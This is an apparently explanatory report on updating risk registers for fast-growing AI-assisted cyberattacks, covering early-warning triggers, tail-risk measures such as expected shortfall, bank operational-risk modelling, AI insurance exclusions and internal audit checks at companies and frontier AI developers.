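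A company can avoid much of this problem by responding in two stages. On an early, doubtful signal, it could spend a little on choosing the software, testing it and agreeing a price. If that preparation cuts the remaining lead time from six months to two, the trigger for the expensive part rises from 5.7% to 11.3%, by which point the evidence should be clearer. The Environment Agency is doing something similar by securing land for a barrier it hasn't yet chosen. With a shorter lead time, the company also needs a less precise estimate of the doubling time.

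### What a company that builds no models can watch

The company can't observe a frequency of 5.7% directly, so it needs signs it can observe, each with its own trigger. The company, values and budgets in this example are invented.

| Sign | Trigger | Action agreed in advance | Owner and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' announcements | A developer says that a model has reached its highest cyber threshold, or that it can't rule this out | Re-estimate all ten AI rows within a week and clear the backlog of urgent fixes | Head of security; existing staff |
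| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | One matches that model on published hacking tests | Start the project to install fixes within hours, if it hasn't started already | IT director; $200,000 |
| Government alerts | The national cyber agency reports a rise in actual attacks or shortens its advice on fixes | Disconnect systems that don't need the internet and watch the rest around the clock | Head of security; $60,000 |
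| The company's own incidents | The supplier's count of attempts stays 40% above January's level for four weeks, or one intruder gets in | Hire outside testers and report to the board | Head of security; $50,000 |

A developer's announcement normally gives the company the most time, but it doesn't show whether criminals will get access. The release of a comparable open-weight model is a stronger sign, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards, but by then the company has little time left. A developer's announcement can therefore warn the company of what open-weight models may be able to do later, though the gap varies.

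Government alerts are harder to dismiss but often come late. In November, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. A company that started a six-month project on the day of OpenAI's August announcement would finish in early February 2027, about five months after the rise began. One that waited for the November alert would finish in May. To be ready by September, a company would have needed a shorter lead time or an earlier start.

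The company's own incidents are the most relevant evidence but the slowest to accumulate, so it should use its supplier's data. A supplier with a thousand similar customers would see 54 attempts a week once incident frequency reached 5.7% a year, up from 38 in January, assuming the chance that an attempt succeeds hasn't changed. Even at January's rate, a week with 54 or more attempts would occur by chance about once every two years. A four-week average that high would almost never occur by chance, but waiting for four weeks of data adds a month to the delay.

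Real counts vary more than this, because one criminal group may attack many customers at once. One bad period can be misleading, as with the Thames Barrier's single year of 50 closures. The count could also stay flat while better AI tools made each attempt more likely to succeed, so the company shouldn't rely on it alone.

Dewar and colleagues want signposts that are unambiguous and hard to fake. A developer may benefit from describing its model as powerful or from playing down its dangers, and a security supplier earns more when customers are worried. The company should prefer signposts from sources with different interests, such as a government's own tests and the security supplier's raw counts.

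### Jumps that give no warning

No trigger helps if the frequency jumps from 4% to 32% overnight, because the company would be above its 16% limit for the whole six months it needed to respond. Dewar and colleagues have a test for such cases. Planners who expect a warning ask whether it will come early enough for the action to take effect, and those who expect none ask whether the action could still work quickly enough after the assumption had failed. If the answer is no, they should consider acting now.

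By that test, the invented company can wait to add an extra check on unusual payments, because adding it takes only a day. It should start now on separating its networks, making backups that an intruder can't reach and practising restoring them, because these all take months. It should also sign a contract with an incident-response firm now, before other companies need the same specialists. Stress tests that work backwards from a ruinous loss can help find other measures that shouldn't wait.

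### Triggers that people move or ignore

A trigger can also fail because nobody acts on it. Mengesha argues that organisations resist written triggers because these expose trade-offs and reduce managers' freedom, which is valuable when organisations compete. Indicators also need staff and up-to-date data. Without them, monitoring becomes periodic check-ins that give no early warning, and managers then see even less reason to fund it.

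In the invented company, the row's owner might propose raising the trigger from 5.7% to 8% just as the frequency reaches 5.7%. The owner might have a good reason, such as new evidence that the doubling time is seven months, which would justify a trigger of 8.8%. But the same proposal could come from someone who didn't want to spend the money this year.

The Environment Agency moves deadlines at scheduled reviews, publishes the old and new dates together and explains the change. As a similar safeguard, the company could record each change to a trigger with its reason, and let only the board change a trigger once an indicator is close to it. It could also have the project start by default unless the board votes to stop it, so that identifiable people would at least be responsible for a decision to ignore the trigger.

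Developers face stronger pressure to move their triggers. Mengesha says their safety policies firmly commit them to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But a company can withdraw such a commitment when keeping it would hurt it too much, as Anthropic did in version 3 of its policy.

### When many organisations must act at once

Mengesha mainly criticises frontier AI policies for concentrating on preventing harm and neglecting how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap and attributes it to incentives. Preparedness benefits society as a whole, but the burden falls on whoever slows development or pays for standby staff, so each organisation has a reason to leave the work to others.

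Uncertainty about the danger makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players could avoid a disaster only if they jointly paid enough. When they didn't know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI developers and governments disagree about which level of capability is dangerous, and they don't know what the others would do if a model reached it.

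Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, and organisations could forfeit a bond if they failed to act on their own triggers. Mengesha says the registry builds on ordinary risk registers, but organisations would file plans for failures that haven't happened yet.

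A registry could expose a problem that the invented company can't see alone, such as two hundred companies all planning to call the same incident-response firm on the same day. It could also make triggers harder to change unnoticed, because the authority would have a dated copy.

The proposal has drawbacks. The plans would be valuable to attackers, which is one reason to restrict access to them, as Mengesha suggests. Companies might file vague plans to protect their bonds, and somebody would have to judge whether a trigger had been met, which was the difficulty behind Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity". Mengesha points to nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness as models, but acknowledges that those systems built trust over decades of practice. Mengesha doesn't test the registry. In a small first trial, a few companies that share a security supplier could exchange their plans and rehearse one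 scenario together.

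## What do tail-risk methods add for rare catastrophes?

The invented company's triggers all concern a loss of about $5m, which it would survive. Some risks on its register could destroy it, and scores rank these especially badly. Two more rows have the same expected loss of $0.5m a year. An outage has a 10% chance of costing $5m, so it scores 9 and is amber. A wipeout, in which attackers destroy the company's and its customers' data, has a 0.1% chance of costing $500m. It scores 5, so it is green and stays with its owner. Ranking by expected loss puts ordinary risks like A and B in the right order, but it ranks the outage and the wipeout equally.

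Banks and insurers use two other measures for tail risk. Value at risk at the 99.5% level is the loss a company exceeds in no more than 0.5% of years. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years.

The worst 0.5% of 1,000 typical years is five years. The outage happens in 100 of the 1,000 years, so each of the worst five costs $5m. The wipeout happens in only one, so the worst five are one year that costs $500m and four that cost nothing, an average of $100m.

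| | Outage | Wipeout |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Matrix score | 9 amber | 5 green |
| Value at risk, 99.5% | $5m | zero |
| Expected shortfall, 99.5% | $5m | $100m |

The matrix understates the wipeout because its top impact band has no upper limit, so a loss of $500m counts the same as one of $101m. Value at risk is worse here because it doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the chosen level. If the wipeout cost $50bn, the matrix score would still be 5 and the value at risk would still be zero, but the expected shortfall would be $10bn.

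The measures also change differently as the likelihood rises. If the chance of a wipeout doubles every four months, expected shortfall reaches $200m after four months and $400m after eight. Value at risk stays at zero for about nine months and then jumps to $500m, while the matrix cell stays green for 17 months.

The company also can't add up the value at risk of separate rows to get the total. If it faces ten independent risks like the wipeout, each has a value at risk of zero, but the chance that at least one happens in a year is about 1%. The value at risk of all ten together is therefore $500m.

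A company that adopts expected shortfall should also check how it is defined. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) defines it as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. For smoothly varying losses, this gives the same answer as averaging a fixed share of the worst years. For the wipeout, the value at risk is zero, so the average includes every year and comes to only $0.5m.

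### Curves for losses nobody has seen

An exceedance curve gives the chance that a year's loss will exceed each possible amount. For the outage and the wipeout together, the chance is about 10% for any amount below $5m and 0.1% for amounts from $5m up to $500m. Directors could compare the curve with a limit, such as a 0.05% chance of losing more than $100m, and see that the company is over it.

Real losses vary more smoothly, and the far end of the curve usually lies beyond any loss on record. Statisticians estimate it with extreme value theory. For most common distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, set out the formula. If a loss is above the threshold u, the chance that it is also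 above x is:

(1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale parameter β stretches the curve, and the shape parameter ξ controls how slowly the chance falls as losses grow. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/β). The table uses $5m for both the threshold u and the scale β.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a loss above $5m is also above $500m | Average of losses above $5m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | effectively zero | $10m |
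| 0.5 | 0.04% | $15m |
| 0.9 | 0.7% | $55m |
| 1 | 1% | infinite |
| 1.4 | 2.9% | infinite |

At a shape of 1, the chance of a loss exceeding x is $5m divided by x. The area under this curve between $5m and $50m adds about $11.5m to the average loss. Each tenfold range after that adds the same amount, so the average is infinite. Expected shortfall is also infinite, but value at risk is still finite.

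Actual losses are always finite, but an average of such data is unreliable. Cirillo and Taleb drew 1,000 losses at random from a similar distribution with a very high upper limit and a true average of 5,940. The sample average was 3,516, about 60% of the true figure.

Such heavy tails are common in practice. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects tail estimates from many fields, including cyber losses and nuclear accidents. The estimates for these two correspond to shape parameters between about 1.4 and 1.7. The cyber estimates come from studies published in 2019 and 2020, before today's AI models existed.

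### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails can overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. His argument starts with a bell curve for future growth in living standards. If economists knew how widely the curve spreads, disasters would be so improbable that they would add little to the expected cost.

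But economists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for every spread that might be true turns the bell curve into one with fatter tails, on which the chance of a disaster falls fairly slowly as its size increases. The value of one more unit of consumption to people who have almost nothing left rises exponentially. Multiplying the two gives a figure with no upper limit, so society should pay any amount today for a little more security later. More data makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem.

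Weitzman got a finite answer by putting a floor under consumption, and that floor depends on how much people value the survival of civilisation. Under his dismal theorem, the answer grows without limit as that value rises, so the analysis depends mainly on a number that nobody knows.

Cirillo and Taleb reply that no loss is infinite. A $10bn loss ruins a bank worth $10bn just as a $15bn loss would, so analysts can cap the bank's losses at its own value. Their method adjusts the tail of the loss distribution to account for the cap, which gives a finite expected shortfall. In one test on banking data, halving the cap from 100 billion to 50 billion lowered the expected shortfall by only 13%, so a rough cap may be good enough for a bank.

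Weitzman had anticipated caps and thought they replaced infinity with a very large number that depends on where the analyst sets the cap. But he accepted that the problem is much smaller when a risk threatens only part of what someone owns. A cap therefore works well for a single bank but poorly for a risk to the whole world.

The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details (Weitzman 2011). Another critique, *Keys to Economics of Global Warming*, accuses Weitzman of treating all climate scenarios as equally likely and assuming that governments will do nothing. The charge about likelihood is unfair because, although Weitzman gave equal weight to 22 studies, he put the chance of eventual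 warming above 10°C at roughly 5% and above 20°C at roughly 1%.

The objection about government action is stronger, because Weitzman's model has only two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away, and gives little weight to what people learn in between. People can respond to bad news if it comes early enough.

### How banks modelled rare losses

Under close supervision, banks have tried harder than almost anyone to calculate tail risk. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, requires banks to hold capital against operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. This includes fraud, lawsuits and cyberattacks. Under the Basel II rules, banks could use their own models to calculate the amount, an option called the Advanced Measurement Approach.

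In a typical model, a bank estimated how many losses it would have in a year and how large each would be. It then simulated many years and found the total loss it would exceed in only one year in 1,000. That total is the value at risk at the 99.9% level.

The data on bank losses were far better than anything available for AI. Moscadelli's *The modelling of operational risk* (2004) analysed about 47,000 losses from 89 banks, divided into eight lines of business. The estimated shape parameter was above 1 in six lines and reached 1.39. A value above 1 implies an infinite mean, so Moscadelli used a median in place of expected shortfall. Allowing for sampling error, Chen and Wang count two lines clearly above 1, and Cirillo and Taleb count three.

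A small error in the shape can more than triple the estimated loss. With the threshold and scale in the table above, one large loss in 1,000 exceeds $2.8bn if the shape is 0.9 and $9.1bn if it is 1.1. With a sample of 1,000 losses, Cirillo and Taleb could estimate the shape only to within about 0.14 either way, so two careful analysts could easily get values as far apart as 0.9 and 1.1.

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing banks' internal models after a review found that the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices made banks hard to compare and eroded confidence in the results. The Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) set out the final reforms and gave further reasons for them. Some banks had not held enough capital to cover their losses in the financial crisis, and internal models had trouble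 predicting some kinds of loss, such as fines for misconduct. Banks also have an incentive to produce low estimates when their own models determine how much capital they need.

A single formula replaced the models. It multiplies a component that rises with the bank's income by a factor based on the bank's own losses over the past ten years. Britain's regulator has postponed the change to 1 January 2027, according to Katalysys' *UK Basel 3.1*.

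The formula's results are easier to compare and harder to manipulate, but less sensitive to risk. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the proposed version and found that it did not respond properly when a bank's risks changed. The ten-year loss record would also be slow to reflect a fast-growing AI risk.

The reform applies to the minimum capital that regulators require, and banks can still model tail losses for their own decisions. But if supervisors couldn't rely on models built from thousands of recorded losses, an AI developer's estimate of a one-in-1,000-year catastrophe deserves much less trust.

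### Applying the methods to AI

The amount of data limits how far into the tail analysts can estimate risk. According to *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017), analysts with N observations from a distribution of this type generally can't estimate expected shortfall reliably for probabilities below some constant divided by N. If the constant is 1, estimating expected shortfall for the worst 0.5% of years takes 200 years of records. The invented company could pool its records with those of similar companies, but the records would not be independent if one AI model could attack all the companies.

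Old records also mislead when attackers' tools improve, but a company can partly allow for this by estimating how often large losses happen separately from how large they are. Suppose a company has a 4% chance a year of a cyber loss above $5m, and the shape parameter of the loss distribution's tail is 1. The chance of a loss above $500m is then 0.04%. If a staged model raises the 4% to 32%, the chance of the larger loss rises to 0.32%, with no new data on catastrophes. This assumes that the shape stays the same. Better AI might change it, for example by letting attackers disable every site at once, and the change would appear in the loss data only afterwards.

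These figures leave out harm to other people. If the invented company is worth $300m, it can't lose $500m. Capping the wipeout at $300m lowers the company's expected shortfall from $100m to $60m, but customers and creditors bear the remaining $200m of the loss. Cirillo and Taleb state that they count only the bank's own losses and leave out any that spread through the financial system. The omission could be much larger for a frontier model developer. OpenAI's framework covers harms of hundreds of billions of dollars, and a developer that calculated its tail risk from its own possible losses would leave out most of that.

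### Working back from the failure

Value at risk, expected shortfall and extreme value theory all need loss data or probabilities that people trust. An exceedance curve can use expert judgement, but it still needs numerical estimates. Reverse stress testing, which bank supervisors promoted after the 2008 financial crisis, needs only a defined failure. Managers choose an outcome that the organisation would not survive and work back to what could cause it.

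The invented company could define failure as being unable to pay its staff and suppliers. If it can absorb losses of $120m and a complete shutdown costs $4m a day, it would fail after 30 days of shutdown.

The managers next look for anything that could keep the systems down for that long. In its last rehearsal, the company restored everything from backups in 12 days, so a shutdown would be fatal only if an attacker also destroyed the backups. The managers then discover that the backups are on the main network and that one administrator's password gives access to both. This weakness isn't on the register, because one owner is responsible for the network and another for the backups.

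Then they consider which steps AI makes easier. A human intruder might need days of unnoticed work to find the backups, and an AI agent might need hours. The AI Security Institute found that two models could solve its hardest simulated network, which is a good reason to assume that attackers can already take this step or soon will be able to.

Finally, the managers look for the cheapest way to break the chain, such as a copy of the data that nobody can reach from the network. If the copy costs $0.6m a year and would prevent the loss of a $300m company, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of that failure is above 0.2%. The directors only need to judge whether the chance is higher than that.

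A developer can use the same method by treating harm to others as the failure. It might start with a customer using its model to shut down a power grid, then list every safeguard that must have failed. The list would show which safeguards depend on each other.

In reverse stress testing, managers can trace only the causes they think of, and they can dismiss an unwelcome scenario as far-fetched. The method also doesn't rank possible failures when the company can't afford to prevent them all. Even so, for a risk like the wipeout, it would probably be more useful than a value-at-risk estimate that nobody could check.

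### What insurers will and won't price

Insurers make money by pricing uncertain losses, so their treatment of AI is a useful test of whether anyone can price the tail risks of AI. Until recently, ordinary policies covered many AI losses because the wording didn't mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers are now explicitly excluding some of these losses. One badly adjusted AI inspection system could pass thousands of faulty products and cause thousands of identical claims, and insurers have few past losses to base a price on.

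In January 2026, Verisk, whose unit drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, and two others are narrower. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that by July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but nobody yet knew how widely they would use them. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warns that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

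Other insurers are selling AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and several newer firms cover false statements by chatbots. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly public documents. Where an insurer had a visible position on a threat, it claimed to cover the threat in 53% of cases, excluded it in 20% and left it unclear in 27%. The 53% is an upper limit because it is based partly on marketing material, not on paid claims.

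None of the products covers a failure at one AI provider that causes losses at many insured companies at once. Leung and colleagues quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who calls this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" that insurers can't readily price, although they might absorb one very large loss.

A policy limit protects an insurer against a single huge claim, much as Cirillo and Taleb's cap does in a bank's model, but it doesn't help if every customer claims together. An insurer with 2,000 policies, each with a $25m limit and a 0.1% yearly chance of a full claim, expects two claims a year, costing $50m. If the claims are independent, it will see more than eight in fewer than one year in 4,000. If one AI failure would trigger all 2,000, the expected cost is the same, but one year in 1,000 costs $50bn, which gives the insurer the same problem as the owner of the wipeout row.

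Insurers' reluctance doesn't prove that the risk is impossible to price. Lyons notes that exclusions for hacking losses came alongside a booming market in dedicated cyber insurance. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that, for now, limits and exclusions leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

The Verisk exclusions apply to general liability insurance, but the invented company would normally claim on its cyber policy after an AI-assisted attack. It should still check that policy's wording, because Leung and colleagues report that insurers are narrowing cyber policies too. It should also compare the policy's limit with the $120m loss that would put it out of business.

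*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by frontier AI companies, with catastrophe bonds to pass some of the risk to investors. A mutual could charge its members more after a loss, so it would depend less on setting the right premiums beforehand. But it would have few members, and a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions could exhaust their combined funds. The paper also suggests strict liability for certain catastrophic harms, which would make a developer pay even if it had not been careless. The developer's own losses would then include more of the harm to others, up to the amount it could pay.

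## What should boards and internal auditors check?

Triggers, staged models and stress tests work only if people keep using them, and a risk's owner is badly placed to judge whether they do. In the invented company, the head of security wrote the 4% figure, chose the evidence for it and looks better if it stays low. Many companies address this problem with the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body.

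The first line is the managers who run the business, who own the risks and must manage them. The second line, often a risk or compliance team, gives them expert help and monitors and challenges their work. Internal audit, the third line, tests whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee. Outside auditors and regulators provide a further check.

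For the AI-attack row, the head of security is the first line. A risk manager in the second line might ask why the row still shows 4% when the security supplier is counting far more attempted break-ins. The internal auditor checks whether the risk manager asked that question and what happened next, rather than producing a separate estimate.

Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* why a board needs internal audit (the third line) as well as risk management (the second line). Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and those executives may tell them what they want to hear. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit reports how reliable that assessment is.

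### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett had already applied the three lines to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The later paper focuses on the third line. Based on public information, Schuett found that frontier developers did not seem to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee.

Researchers who build a model often run its evaluations too, and they have reasons to play down worrying results. An internal auditor could sit in on their discussions of the results and question their interpretation. Auditors could also interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or only completes the paperwork, and they could take reports of misconduct from employees who fear retaliation.

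Schuett names three limits of internal audit: audits add friction, senior managers can capture the audit team, and the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. The last may be the hardest to fix at a frontier developer, because few people understand both auditing and dangerous-capability tests. Capture is also a concern in banking. Xiao (2026) reports in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers warn that the United States is replacing supervisors with auditors, and that this could compromise the auditors' independence.

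Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but they don't establish that it causes either. None of them covers a frontier AI developer, so the case for internal audit at these companies rests on analogy.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares how quickly different findings go out of date. Findings about a model's behaviour age fastest, because users keep discovering new ways round its safeguards. Findings about surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, last longer. Findings about who may approve a release last longest, but they can be misleading on their own. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, but an auditor who read only the register would have missed the known, unpatched flaws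 that attackers used.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate. A developer can give this job to an internal audit team, outsiders, or both. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists, partly because this limits how many people outside the company see sensitive material.

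### How often auditors look again

Auditors work from an audit plan that usually covers the next 12 months. The IIA's Standard 9.4 requires them to base it on a documented risk assessment that they renew at least once a year. They must also update the plan promptly when the organisation's risks change.

The IIA's accompanying guidance, *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* (2025), is not mandatory but goes further. It urges auditors to assess risks more often than yearly, "even continuously", and suggests revising the plan every quarter or keeping it open to change at any time. An auditor who assessed risks each January and ignored the rise in AI-assisted attacks until the next assessment would meet the yearly minimum but break the rule on prompt updates.

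Auditors can update the plan without repeating every audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, moderate ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36. Formal audits more than once a year are rare because each takes weeks of work from auditors and the people they audit. Even a quicker, narrower review takes six to eight weeks, during which a risk that doubles every four months grows by roughly a third.

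Auditors therefore can't check the 4% figure fast enough to keep up with its changes. They can do more by testing the arrangements for updating it, because those change slowly. If an audit finds in March that nobody is watching the indicator, that finding will probably still matter in May.

### What surveys of practice show

The best recent evidence on audit priorities comes from the Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2027*, an interim report on a survey of 797 heads of internal audit and senior auditors across Europe. The survey ran from 2 March to 7 April 2026, and respondents compared 16 kinds of risk.

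| | Cybersecurity and data security | Digital disruption, new technologies and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 1st | 2nd |
| Severity | 1st | 2nd |
| Maturity of risk management | 2nd | 16th |
| Audit time and effort | 1st | 8th |
| Adequacy of audit coverage | 3rd | 12th |

Auditors know about the gap, and 57% had increased their coverage of digital disruption and AI since the previous year's plan, the largest rise for any risk. The Chartered IIA concludes that annual planning can lag behind the risks boards face.

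The survey's categories could hide the invented company's problem. The definition of digital disruption mentions the risks of adopting AI, but an attack by somebody else's AI would count as cybersecurity, where auditors are fairly confident in their organisations' risk management. A row of a company's risk register could combine mature controls with an outdated likelihood score. None of the survey's seven questions covered the age of the evidence behind a risk score.

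A larger but older global survey had similar results. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Risk in Focus* surveyed 4,073 people between 28 April and 6 June 2025. Of these respondents, 48% rated digital disruption, including AI, as a top-five risk, up nine percentage points in a year, according to the IIA's *New Report Reveals Geopolitical Uncertainty and Digital Disruption Risks on the Rise* (2025).

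Auditors also use AI themselves. Gartner (2026) polled audit leaders at a webinar and found that 93% reported some use of AI, although 60% of audit functions lacked a formal strategy for it. Webinar attendees may be more interested in AI than other auditors. Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports similar use, at 90%, and finds that 77% of audit functions include AI assessments in their plans.

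Including AI in a plan is weak evidence that the checks are good. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, writes that most organisations have a policy on AI but far fewer test whether it works. Audit committees are in a similar position. Cohn (2026), in *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI*, reports a survey by Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, an American industry body, showing that committees were overseeing AI more while their members' readiness was still developing.

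Risk teams have been more cautious about using AI. Risk.net's latest benchmarking study found that enterprise risk teams were still testing most of their uses of it (Ye, 2026, *Risk managers go softly-softly on AI adoption*). Many companies will therefore need a person to watch the indicators for some time.

The accounting press has begun to question risk scores. In October, Edwards (2026) argued in *Why AI Requires CPAs to Look Beyond Traditional Risk Scores* that certified public accountants should help clients understand how financial and nonfinancial risks connect. This is sound advice for a company whose risk register has ten AI rows with the same cause, but the auditor must still decide what to test in each row.

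### The intervals in laws and company policies

Frontier developers have outside deadlines for some of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the company's deadlines under the EU Code and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. SB 53 also requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a deadline for reporting safety incidents.

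| Rule or policy | What the developer must do | Regular interval | What brings action sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Decide whether to update the risk report on its most capable models | 6 months | Reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| SB 53 | Review its safety framework | 12 months | A new model needs its own published report |
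| SB 53 | Summarise risks from internal use | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | |
| RAISE Act | Report a safety incident | None | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| Anthropic's policy | Publish a Risk Report | 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or 30 days after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |

A decision every six months does not guarantee an updated report. Under the Code, OpenAI doesn't have to update a report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. An auditor should ask to see the reasoning each time the company relies on one of these exceptions.

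The RAISE deadline starts only once something has gone wrong, so it does nothing to keep an estimate current.

Anthropic's regular interval between Risk Reports is shorter than the yearly review in SB 53, but the evidence can be older than that interval. A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report appears six months later, readers could by then be relying on information that is seven months old. A risk that doubled every four months would have more than tripled in that time.

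The 30-day rule for internal models narrows that gap, but the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, so a slow determination delays the deadline. An auditor should therefore compare the date of the determination with the date staff first had the test results that supported it.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. Under its policy, this review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review by publishing every report on time with the right signatures, even if a risk it rated "low" was really high.

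Other provisions deal with substance. An outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the published version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. In each report, Anthropic must also discuss whether its decisions since the last report to use powerful models internally still seem reasonable. This is useful, although the company is reviewing its own decisions.

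### Four tests for a row in the register

An ordinary company can't commission a review of this kind for every risk, but its auditor can test the ten AI rows in a few days, mostly by comparing dates.

The quickest test is whether a row's evidence is older than the latest relevant model. The auditor needs the date of the newest evidence, because the head of security may have reviewed the row on 1 July using last year's insurance claims. The row passes if it has evidence newer than the model, or a dated note explaining why the model doesn't change the estimate. One release could make all ten rows fail. The company should decide beforehand which releases are relevant, so that people don't argue about whether a release counts each time a score looks out of date.

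Next, the auditor finds out who watches the indicator. The answer should be a named person rather than "the security team", whose members can each assume that a colleague is doing it. The auditor should ask this person to open the latest reading and say what value would trigger the agreed action. The auditor could also ask who did the job during the person's last holiday.

The third test is whether a trigger was met and, if so, whether anyone acted. The auditor should work from the raw data, since a log written by the row's owner would leave out any trigger that the owner missed. Suppose that at the end of March the security supplier's count of attempts met the company's trigger for hiring outside testers. The auditor finds the weekly emails unopened and learns that the testers started on 1 June. With a four-month doubling time, the frequency of attacks rose from 6.7% to 9.5% a year during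 those two months.

If no trigger fired, the auditor should ask whether one should have, because a trigger set too high leaves the log just as empty as a year with no significant change in risk. The auditor should also check whether anyone changed the trigger shortly before the indicator would have reached it.

Last, the auditor compares past likelihoods with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Here are five invented rows from last year's register:

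| Risk | Chance given in January | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood at the warehouse | 2% | No | 0.0004 |
| AI attack through an unpatched flaw | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| Cloud supplier fails for a day | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Attempted fraud with a cloned voice | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| A key engineer leaves | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |

The average score is 0.196. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and writing 50% in every row would score 0.25. Most of the error comes from the cloud supplier row, so the auditor would start there, though five rows are far too few to tell a bad estimate from bad luck.

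The Brier score is weakest for rare events, including the AI attack. If the attack's frequency doubled every four months, the chance of at least one during the year was about 13%, so 4% was a poor estimate. But because no attack happened, the 4% estimate scores 0.0016 and the 13% estimate scores a worse 0.0169. An auditor would need roughly 200 independent rows like this one to be fairly confident that the better estimates would score better overall.

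Risk owners can make the test more useful by also forecasting events whose outcomes will be known soon. Each month, the head of security could estimate the probability that the supplier's count will pass a certain number by the end of the following month, or that a new open-weight model will match a named rival on hacking tests. Ten such forecasts a month would give the auditor 120 to score in a year. The scores would show whether the head of security judges the speed of change well, but not whether the estimated loss from an attack is right.

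The audit committee needs less detail than this. It could ask how many AI rows in the register rely on evidence that predates the latest relevant model, which triggers fired and how long it took anyone to act, and which triggers managers changed. The answers would fit on half a page beside the heat map.

### The row as an auditor should find it

The invented company's full row in January was: an attacker using AI exploits an unpatched flaw; owner, head of security; likelihood 2, impact 3, score 6, amber; next review in January. The version below, also invented, is what an auditor should find in mid-July if the company has followed its plan and the frequency has doubled every four months.

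| Field | Entry on 1 July |
|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals using AI exploit an unpatched flaw and stop the company's systems |
| Owner and challenger | Head of security; the risk manager questioned the estimate on 29 June |
| Likelihood | 11% a year, plausible range 3 to 40% (January: 4%) |
| Loss per attack | About $5m, plausible range $0.5m to $50m |
| Evidence and its date | June: supplier counted 108 attempts a week across 1,000 clients, up from 38 in January. April: outside testers got in on two of ten tries, as January's estimate assumed |
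| Strength of evidence | Weak. The April test predates a stronger model released on 12 June; testers will repeat it by 31 July |
| Indicator and watcher | Supplier's weekly count; a named security analyst, with a named deputy |
| Trigger | An estimated 5.7% a year, reached in early March |
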